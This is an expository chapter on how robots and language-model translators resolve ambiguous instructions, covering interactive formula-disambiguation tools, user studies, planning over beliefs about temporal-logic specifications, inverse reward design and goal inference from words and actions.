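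A tool can also ask the user about a feature of the task rather than a run. DialogueSTL, the tool presented in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), asks four kinds of question. In one case, a question about the order of the tasks reduces nine candidates to three. Such questions are quick to answer, but somebody has to anticipate which features might be unclear, whereas a solver can find a distinguishing run for any two formulas that differ.

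### Hundreds of candidates

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues built a tool called ARTEMIS for large sets of candidate formulas. They tested it on five collections totaling 218 requirements, from fields such as aviation, robotics and health care. For three of the collections, they asked domain experts to list every formula that would be a reasonable interpretation of each requirement. One requirement for a medical ventilator had 64 such formulas.

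ARTEMIS first has a language model split a requirement into parts and propose several structured-English versions of each. The user checks that the split leaves nothing out, then accepts or rejects short traces for one part at a time. For example, under one aviation requirement, exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" in certain conditions. This wording leaves unclear when the pull-up must begin and how long it must last. ARTEMIS has nine candidates for this part, including "immediately", "at next point" and "eventually". The traces for it show only whether the pull-up is on at each step, and the sensor limits appear in separate questions.

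For each question, a solver searches for the trace that will eliminate the most candidates even if the user gives the less helpful answer. In the pull-up example, ARTEMIS reaches the right candidate in three questions, while comparing pairs could take eight. Across all the requirements, no case needed more than 11 traces, while LtlTalk's method needed up to 93. The average saving was only a factor of 1.74, because many requirements had few candidates. Computing the traces took 19 seconds on average, but over 40 minutes in the slowest case.

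These numbers come from a simulated user who never makes a mistake. That matters more for ARTEMIS than for a slower method, because ARTEMIS halves the candidates with each answer and so has no extra answers to correct an error. Someone who judges 95 per cent of traces correctly has a 57 per cent chance of getting 11 in a row right (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57).

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues also added the experts' formulas to the candidates, which guaranteed that the list included an acceptable one. When they tested the language model alone, it failed to produce an acceptable formula for 14 per cent of the requirements within 1,000 attempts. Without the experts' formulas, even perfectly efficient questioning would have led to a wrong formula or none for those requirements.

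### Allowing for mistakes

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool designed for users who make mistakes. PICK shows two examples at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each or marks it as unsure. Accepting an example counts as a vote for every candidate that allows it and against every candidate that forbids it. Rejecting an example counts as a vote against every candidate that allows it, but not as a vote for the rest. PICK eliminates a candidate after two votes against it, and the last one left wins only if it has at least one vote in its favour.

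Let φ₃ be the "until" formula, which requires the robot to avoid A only on the way. The table shows the votes from a user who means φ₃.

| Run, within the ten seconds | Answer | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through A, then to B | Reject | Against | – | – |
| To B, then into A | Accept | For | Against | For |
| Through A twice, then to B | Reject | Against | – | – |
| To C, then into A | Accept | Against | Against | For |

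The first two answers would be enough to identify φ₃ if the user never made mistakes. PICK eliminates φ₁ and φ₂ only after the other two, so the user answers twice as many questions, but one careless click cannot eliminate the right formula. In pilot studies where a single vote against a formula eliminated it, many people eliminated every candidate.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested PICK with people recruited online. In two of the studies, one group of 50 chose from a list of candidates without PICK. Another group of 50 judged examples with the list in view, and a third group judged examples without seeing the list. The candidates were regular expressions (patterns for text such as dates) or access-control policies (rules about who may see or change what). The table gives the percentage who ended with the right result.

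| Problem | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times of day | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Dates (no candidate correct) | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Policy for accounting documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Policy for grading | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Policy for computer systems | 46 | 60 | 64 |

People who judged examples did better on every problem, though some of the differences could be chance. The dates problem is the most relevant to a missing reading, because every candidate was wrong and the right response was to reject them all. Only about a quarter of the people who read the patterns did so, compared with about two thirds of those who judged examples. Thirteen people in the list-only group said they regularly used regular expressions, but none of them got both the dates problem and the problem about words made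 of a and b right. Seeing the list while judging examples made no significant difference.

The two methods also seem to have led to different kinds of mistakes. In the policy study, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate, including the correct one. People who read the list more often chose a policy that was subtly wrong. Rejecting everything is annoying, but the user at least knows they haven't found an answer yet. Prasad, Austen and colleagues had not planned this comparison and present it only as something to investigate.

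### Novices and temporal logic

The third study of PICK used LTL. Fifty people with no assumed knowledge of LTL judged traces for three sentences about coloured lights, taken from the research on LTL misconceptions by Greenman and others. The candidates were the formulas, right and wrong, that people with LTL training had written for these sentences. One sentence requires the red light to be on in exactly one state, and two of its candidates are

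(¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r)

F(r ∧ X G ¬r).

The difference between the two formulas is hard to see from reading them. The lower one requires only that there is a last time at which the red light is on, so it is true of a trace where the light is on at steps 2 and 4. Someone who has never seen a temporal operator can look at that trace, see that the light is on twice, and reject it.

The novices got 56 per cent of their answers right. In the two earlier studies, people who knew LTL got 43 and 44 per cent right on the same sentences. The comparison somewhat favours PICK, because the earlier participants had to write a formula, while the novices always had the correct one among the hidden candidates. Most of the advantage also came from the sentence about exactly one state, and the differences for the other two sentences were not statistically significant.

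Even with clear sentences and a correct candidate available, 44 per cent of the results were wrong. The number of questions was also far above log₂ n. In *Eventually, Understanding*, a set of slides about the work, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues report that the median user judged 13 traces for nine candidates, 10 for seven and 8 for three. One reason is that, in the studies, PICK selected a candidate only after four votes in its favour. A robot's owner may be willing to judge 13 traces for a rule that will apply for years, but probably not for every errand.

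Tools can reduce this burden by reusing answers. After learning "take one red item from (7,4)", LtlTalk can also interpret "take every triangle item from (4,0)" without asking the user any questions. When a PICK user rewords a request because no candidate fits, the tool applies all the user's earlier judgments to the new candidates, so they don't have to start again.

### Judging a whole formula

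Deciding whether a formula is right as a whole is much harder. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with an STL specification for the blue team's plans. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no plan satisfied it. Each person judged 30 cases, and on average they got 45 per cent right, compared with 33 per cent for guessing evenly among the three answers.

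Participants saw the specifications as formulas, English text or decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. People familiar with formal methods did better than others, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Participants were also biased towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone checking φ₁ this way would picture the robot driving around A to B, see that the formula allows it, and never consider the shortcut.

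This is a reason not to show users a single restatement and ask whether it is correct. They are likely to say yes. Siu and colleagues suggest presenting several specifications, with examples of what each allows, and asking which is valid. Their results don't show that restatements are useless, because their English text was a symbol-by-symbol translation that did not point out how one formula differs from another. A restatement focused on the difference, like the ones above for φ₁ and φ₂, might work much better, but none of these studies tested one.

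Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues in which students and researchers judged whether a single trace satisfies a given LTL formula, and accuracy was higher than in the game. But participants had more trouble with traces that violate the formula than with those that satisfy it, and in one group of students the numbers of right and wrong answers for violating traces did not differ significantly. PICK's users have an even easier task, because they compare the trace with an English sentence instead of a formula. But if they also lean towards accepting traces, they will tend to end up with a formula that is too weak.

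### Editing the translation of each phrase

nl2spec, a 2023 tool by Cosler and colleagues, shows users how the model translated each phrase, with each translation on a separate line. For a sentence about two grants, one line pairs "do not hold at the same time" with ¬(g₀ ∧ g₁). The user can change, delete or add lines, and the model then translates the sentence again with the corrected lines in its prompt. The tool runs the model several times, shows the most common translation of each phrase, and offers the others in a menu.

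This makes it easier to find an error in a long formula, and errors were common. With the language model Codex, nl2spec correctly translated 44.4 per cent of 36 difficult sentences before any editing. Correct phrase translations help a model but don't guarantee a correct result. Cosler and colleagues gave another model, Bloom, the phrase translations from Codex for 11 sentences that Codex had translated correctly and Bloom had not. Bloom then got 4 of the 11 right.

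A list of phrases can hide an ambiguity of scope. For the robot, "reach B", "reach C" and "avoiding A" each have the same translation under both readings, so a user could check and approve all three lines without choosing between φ₁ and φ₂. To choose, the user has to add a line for a longer phrase, such as "reach C while avoiding A", and will do so only after noticing the ambiguity. The user must also be able to read formulas, so the findings of Siu and colleagues are more worrying here than for a tool that shows only runs. Editing best suits engineers who know temporal logic and want to correct a translation quickly.

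### Users who had not decided

All these methods are meant to find a formula that matches what the user has in mind, but the user may have nothing in mind about the case in question. Someone who wrote the brake requirement might never have thought about when the autopilot may come on again. In that case, their answer is a new decision rather than a report of what they meant.

The user's choice may depend on how the tool presents it. A user who sees the autopilot switch itself back on in heavy traffic will probably reject that run, but might have accepted it on an empty road. The formula based on that rejection will apply on both roads. Showing several runs in different circumstances gives the user a better chance of noticing this before choosing a rule.

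Undecided users may also contradict themselves, accepting one run and rejecting another that doesn't differ in any way they care about. In PICK, this can eliminate every candidate formula. Prasad, Austen and colleagues point out that the same thing happens when the user misjudges a run by accident or when the right formula was never on the list, so the tool can report a problem but can't identify its cause. It lists all the earlier judgments so that the user can look for a mistake. If there isn't one, the user can reword the request and get new candidates.

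Some questions have no right answer. Prasad, Austen and colleagues give the example of a pattern that should match the countries of North America, where people can reasonably disagree about whether to include the Caribbean. The user has to pick a definition, but if a policy or safety requirement affects other people, the user may not be entitled to pick it alone. Whoever decides should record the decision in the written requirement as well as in the formula. Otherwise the next person to formalise "If the driver brakes, the autopilot must turn off" will face the same ambiguity and may resolve it differently.

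## Planning while several readings remain possible

A robot may have to act before the user has chosen a reading, or when there is nobody to ask. It can still plan if it has a belief over formulas, which gives each candidate a probability of being the one the user intended. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) uses such a belief as the task specification in place of a single formula. The method uses LTL, but it also fits the running example, because F[0,10]B can be written in LTL when time moves in whole seconds. The LTL formula is true if B holds at one or more of the eleven steps from 0 to 10.

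### Four ways to satisfy a belief

A run can satisfy some candidate formulas and violate others, so it is unclear what it means for a run to satisfy a belief over them. Shah and colleagues propose four criteria. Let s(φ) be 1 if the run satisfies φ and −1 if it violates φ, and let P(φ) be the probability of φ.

| Criterion | Score of a run |
|---|---|
| Most likely | s(φ*), where φ* is the formula with the highest probability |
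| Maximum coverage | Σ s(φ), over all candidates |
| Minimum regret | Σ P(φ) s(φ), over all candidates |
| Chance constrained | Σ P(φ) s(φ), over the most likely candidates only |

The chance-constrained criterion uses a chosen risk limit δ. The planner selects formulas from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, and ignores the rest.

The name "minimum regret" is a little misleading. In decision theory, regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available, and a common rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. Here the term means probability-weighted satisfaction. A follow-up paper, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), converts the score R into a probability that the run is acceptable, (1 + R)/2, so maximising the score means choosing the run most likely to be acceptable.

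The next table scores three runs for the running example, using the parser-based probabilities of 0.677 for φ₁ and 0.323 for φ₂.

| Run | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through A to B | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Detour around A to B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Staying at the start | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The most likely criterion gives the shortcut and the detour the same score, so the choice depends on something else, such as speed. In some of their experiments, Shah and colleagues multiply the score by 0.95 for each step of delay. The shortcut reaches B at second 6 and the detour at second 9, so their discounted scores are 0.74 and 0.63, and the robot takes the shortcut through A. Under the minimum regret criterion, the discounted scores are 0.26 and 0.63, so the robot takes the detour.

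Under the chance-constrained criterion with a 5 per cent risk limit, the planner keeps both formulas for this instruction because φ₁ alone has a probability below 95 per cent. But for "reach B, then C, while avoiding A", the narrow reading has a probability of 0.990, so the planner drops the cautious reading, in which the robot avoids A from the start.

Minimum regret does not protect the cautious reading of that instruction very well either. A run that crosses A on the way to B scores 0.98, and one that avoids A scores 1. If avoiding A takes even one second longer, the discount reduces that run's score to 0.95, so the robot crosses A.

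Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, and minimum regret when a program has inferred them from demonstrations. The other two criteria save computing time when a few formulas have most of the probability. Maximum coverage has a weakness when a program generates the candidate formulas, because it counts formulas and ignores their probabilities. If a language model writes the same reading in three slightly different ways, maximum coverage counts it three times.

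### Turning a belief into a planning problem

Many planning and learning algorithms work on a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions, a probability for each possible next state, and rewards that depend only on the current state. Temporal formulas don't fit this model directly, because the robot's current position doesn't show whether it passed through A earlier.

The solution is to include in each state what remains of every formula. After each step, a program rewrites each formula into the condition that the rest of the run has to meet. In an example from Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, a robot is laying a table. Two candidate formulas both forbid the fork and require the bowl. The strict one, with probability 0.3, also requires the plate to be on the table before the bowl. The loose one has probability 0.7.

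| What the robot has placed | Strict formula | Loose formula | Minimum-regret score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Needs plate, then bowl | Needs bowl | – |
| Plate | Needs bowl | Needs bowl | – |
| Plate, then bowl | Satisfied | Satisfied | 1.0 |
| Bowl without plate | Violated | Satisfied | 0.4 |
| Fork | Violated | Violated | −1.0 |

The strict formula has four states and the loose one has three, but of the twelve combinations, only the five in the table can occur. For instance, no run satisfies the strict formula and violates the loose one, because the strict formula entails the loose one. In the worst case the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of formulas, but it is much lower when the formulas are related.

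The program then pairs each of these rows with each state of the physical world. This produces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the robot can learn a plan for it by trial and error. An action's effect on the world doesn't depend on what remains of the formulas, so the robot can use each attempt to update its estimates for every row at once. This makes learning faster than one would expect from the number of states.

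### Setting a dinner table

Shah and colleagues tested the method on a larger version of the table task, with eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl form a stack, so the robot has to place them in that order, which leaves 6,720 valid orders for all eight objects. The belief came from 30 human demonstrations and contained 25 formulas, of which the correct one was the fourth most likely.

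The formulas had 3,025 combined states and the table had 256, which made 774,400 combinations. The researchers trained separate plans for three of the criteria, using two risk limits for the chance-constrained one. They ran each plan 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations in 20 robot runs | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders in simulation |
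|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, and the robot broke that rule in about half of its runs. Adding two more formulas almost eliminated the violations. This is strong evidence against planning from the most likely formula alone, at least when the belief is as uncertain as this one. Shah and colleagues chose the belief based on 30 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain they had.

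Caution made the minimum-regret plan less varied. It used fewer than a third of the valid orders, presumably because some of the 25 formulas contained rules that weren't part of the task. This hardly matters for a dinner table, but a robot in a crowded kitchen might need the other orders when something is in its way.

### Nested and conflicting readings

Two readings are nested when one entails the other, as φ₂ entails φ₁. A plan that satisfies the stronger reading also satisfies the weaker one, and its only drawback is the effect of the extra restriction, such as the three seconds added by the detour. If the detour added no time, a planner using either minimum regret or maximum coverage would choose it whether φ₂ had a probability of 0.323 or 0.001.

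Some readings overlap without being nested. If the instruction is "Drive to the bank", a robot with enough time can visit both a riverbank and a financial bank. Shah and colleagues give a similar case with three formulas, each requiring a visit to a different place, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. Under minimum regret or maximum coverage, the robot visits all three places. With a risk limit of 30 per cent, the planner drops the formula whose probability is 0.25, so only visits to the other two places are guaranteed.

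Readings conflict when no run satisfies them all. If the instruction is "Wait at the bank from noon until one", the robot can't spend the whole hour at both a riverbank and a financial bank. In another case from Shah and colleagues, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid a visit to a place, and a third with probability 0.8 requires one. Maximum coverage favours the first two, by a score of 1 to −1, although the user probably meant the third. Minimum regret favours the third, by a score of 0.6 to −0.6.

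A 20 per cent chance of doing something the user wanted to forbid may still be too high. None of the four criteria includes an option to stop and ask, so the planner always returns the run with the best score. However, the minimum regret score can reveal a conflict because, before any discount for delay, it reaches 1 only when a run satisfies every candidate. If the robot's actions have predictable results and the best available score is below 1, every plan violates at least one candidate, and the system should ask the user or stop.

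The map can also create this problem for nested readings. If every route to B or C within ten seconds crosses A, no plan satisfies φ₂. Minimum regret ranks the shortcut, at 0.35, above staying at the start, at −1, so the robot drives through A. The user might have preferred it to arrive late. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (Kamale, Yu and Vasile, 2025) describes how to plan for tasks that a robot can't complete in full, using the user's preferences about which requirements to relax, but the user must state those preferences in advance.

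### A stated objective as evidence

Even a formula the user has approved may not settle what the user wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) make this argument about reward functions, which assign numbers to outcomes. A designer chooses a reward function with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but much weaker evidence of what the designer wants in others.

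In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer tests the reward function on maps with only dirt, grass and a target, and never thinks of lava. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot should treat the two functions as equally likely, even though the engineer wrote only one of them.

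To make this precise, let w be the reward the designer truly wants and w̃ the one the designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is the average true reward, measured by w, that a robot would earn on the test maps if it planned with w̃. The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a belief about w.

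A robot that maximises average reward over its belief about the reward function is planning with a single averaged reward function, which ignores its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the best worst-case reward across all plausible reward functions. On simulated maps with 5 per cent lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It avoided lava reliably when its sensors could identify each terrain, but did worse when it relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets.

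The same reasoning applies to formulas. Suppose a user approves after watching the robot follow φ₁ in a room where A is not on the way to B. The robot would have taken the same route under φ₂, so the approval isn't evidence against φ₂. If the wet floor is later in the robot's path, the robot should again consider both readings possible.

A worst-case planner for formulas would score each run by the lowest s(φ) among the candidates. The detour scores 1, while the shortcut and staying at the start both score −1. If the detour is impossible, this planner does not favour driving through A over staying at the start, whereas a minimum-regret planner does. The worst-case planner also ignores the probabilities, so a reading with a probability of 1 per cent has as much influence as one with 99 per cent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) limits the worst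 case by considering only true rewards that have a given degree of correlation with the stated one.

### Inferring the goal from words and actions

People often rely on the situation to make an instruction clear. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, present CLIPS, a program that combines an instruction with what the speaker is doing. It assumes that the speaker has a plan for both parties, acts on it more or less sensibly, and mentions part of it. For each possible goal and plan, it computes

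P(goal, plan | evidence) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(words | plan) × P(speaker's actions | plan).

A language model estimates how likely the speaker's words are under each plan. The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals. It doesn't count its own past actions as evidence. If it did, it might infer from having stood still that the speaker didn't need help.

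The effect on the robot instruction could be large. Suppose the user walks to B ahead of the robot, going around A. If people who mean φ₂ do this 95 per cent of the time and people who mean φ₁ do it 30 per cent of the time, the probability of φ₂ rises from 0.32 to 0.60.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 25 problems in a simulated household and 30 in a grid world, where the speaker needs keys to reach one of four gems. The table gives the average probability that each version assigned to the true goal.

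| Evidence | Keys and gems | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

On the keys-and-gems problems, 100 people averaged 0.67, while GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, scored 0.29. This comparison is out of date because current models are far more capable.

CLIPS was better at helping than at identifying goals. In the grid world, 97 per cent of the help it chose was correct, because different goals often call for the same help. In one problem, the speaker asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. One leads to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS unlocks that one without identifying which gem the speaker wants. This resembles choosing the detour, which is acceptable under both φ₁ and φ₂.

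CLIPS needs a complete list of possible goals, which it initially treats as equally likely. *CEMIR vs. FISER*, a 2026 comparison of intent-recognition methods, calls hand-written goal lists a limitation of Bayesian approaches in general. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to propose and score the goals. Its robot, BALI, helps a person cook after hearing a preference such as "something sweet and healthy". BALI prefers actions that suit several plausible dishes, and asks a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting.

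In 967 simulated cooking tasks, BALI without questions identified the right dish 57.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GOOD, an earlier method that uses only dialogue and reached 56.7 per cent. But BALI made only 4.9 mistakes per task, while GOOD made 13.4. As with CLIPS, good planning under uncertainty seems to have helped even though the robot's best guess was often wrong. With roughly two questions per task and a larger language model, BALI's accuracy rose to 78.9 per cent and its mistakes fell to 3.1 per task.

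All of these results involve simulated people who never change their minds. In a real room, the robot is also uncertain about the world around it. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, published in 2026, uses a single belief to represent what would count as success, where the relevant objects are, and how the robot has to handle them.

### Where the probabilities come from

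The probabilities of the readings matter most when the readings conflict or when caution has serious drawbacks, which is also when a bad estimate does the most harm. The parser's scores, for example, don't measure how likely a user is to mean each reading.

Demonstrations have a different bias. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* describes a 2021 method that starts with common patterns of temporal formula and updates their probabilities as people demonstrate a task. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah use a rule that favours strict formulas. When a demonstration satisfies two formulas, each extra clause in one doubles its odds relative to the other. In the small table example, the strict formula has one more clause than the loose one, so its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.63 if the user puts the plate down before the bowl in two demonstrations.

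The doubling makes sense if people who don't care about the order choose it at random each time. But people have habits, and someone may put the plate down first every day without thinking of it as a rule. In simulations, learning from demonstrations alone produced beliefs that were confident but often wrong. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah suggest that repeated identical demonstrations were one cause.

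Another option is to calibrate a translator on examples with known answers. In *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model builds an LTL formula piece by piece. At each step, the program keeps a set of possible next pieces, large enough to contain the correct one at a confidence level the user chooses. If more than one piece remains, a second language model produces its own set, and the program keeps only the pieces in both. If several are left, it asks the user, and if none is left, it stops. In one test, 99 per cent of translations were correct, and the user intervention rate was 0.378 per cent.

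This guarantee holds only for instructions that resemble the calibration examples, and it assumes that each instruction has one correct meaning. If an annotator always marked φ₂ as correct, the program would be well calibrated to the annotator's choices. The user also won't be asked about a real ambiguity if the first model keeps the pieces for both readings but the second keeps only those for φ₂.

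### Missing readings and unequal harms

A run with a perfect score satisfies every formula on the list, but if the user meant something that isn't listed, whether the run satisfies it depends on how that meaning relates to the listed formulas. Suppose the user wants the robot to avoid A only until it arrives, which neither φ₁ nor φ₂ expresses. Every run that satisfies φ₂ also meets this requirement, so a cautious planner gets it right by luck. Something similar may have happened in the dinner table experiment. Under the 30 per cent risk limit, the planner kept only the three most likely formulas, which did not include the correct one, yet the robot broke a rule in only 13 of 20,000 runs.

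But if the user also wants the robot to stay at B, caution about A won't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for rewards, saying that their method can't be expected to work unless the belief includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

The four criteria also give every violation the same penalty. Under φ₂, arriving a second late and driving into a group of people both score −1. If the detour has a penalty of 1 unit, a planner that accounts for harm would take it when the probability of φ₂ times the harm of violating φ₂ is more than 1. With a probability of 0.323, the harm only has to exceed about 3 units. For the cautious reading of "B, then C", with a probability of 0.010, it has to exceed about 100, which is likely if people are working in A but unlikely if A is a patch of carpet. Somebody has to supply these values, and they may be as hard to elicit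 as the intended formula.

The stronger formula isn't always less harmful. If the robot is carrying medicine to someone who needs it immediately, the delay from the detour could do more harm than crossing a wet floor.

### The cost of caution

A robot that avoids everything uncertain will miss good opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The problem grows with the number of candidate readings, and a few far-fetched ones could leave a worst-case planner with no permitted actions.

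The workshop paper *Notions of Safety with Uncertainty in Specifications* describes a car that comes up behind a stopped vehicle on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. The rules forbid crossing the line, but most drivers would pass carefully when the other lane is clear. Satisfying every rule is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and a car that always follows every rule may wait indefinitely.

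Shah, Wadhwania and Shah try to reduce excessive caution by having the robot perform the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to one half, and asking the user to judge it. In their study, 27 people each used two demonstrations and three such questions to teach a robot to lay a table. The robot then laid the table three times for each person without a mistake, although the correct formula was the most likely one for only 16 of the 27. However, the test counted only wrong table settings, so a robot that followed unnecessary rules would also have passed.
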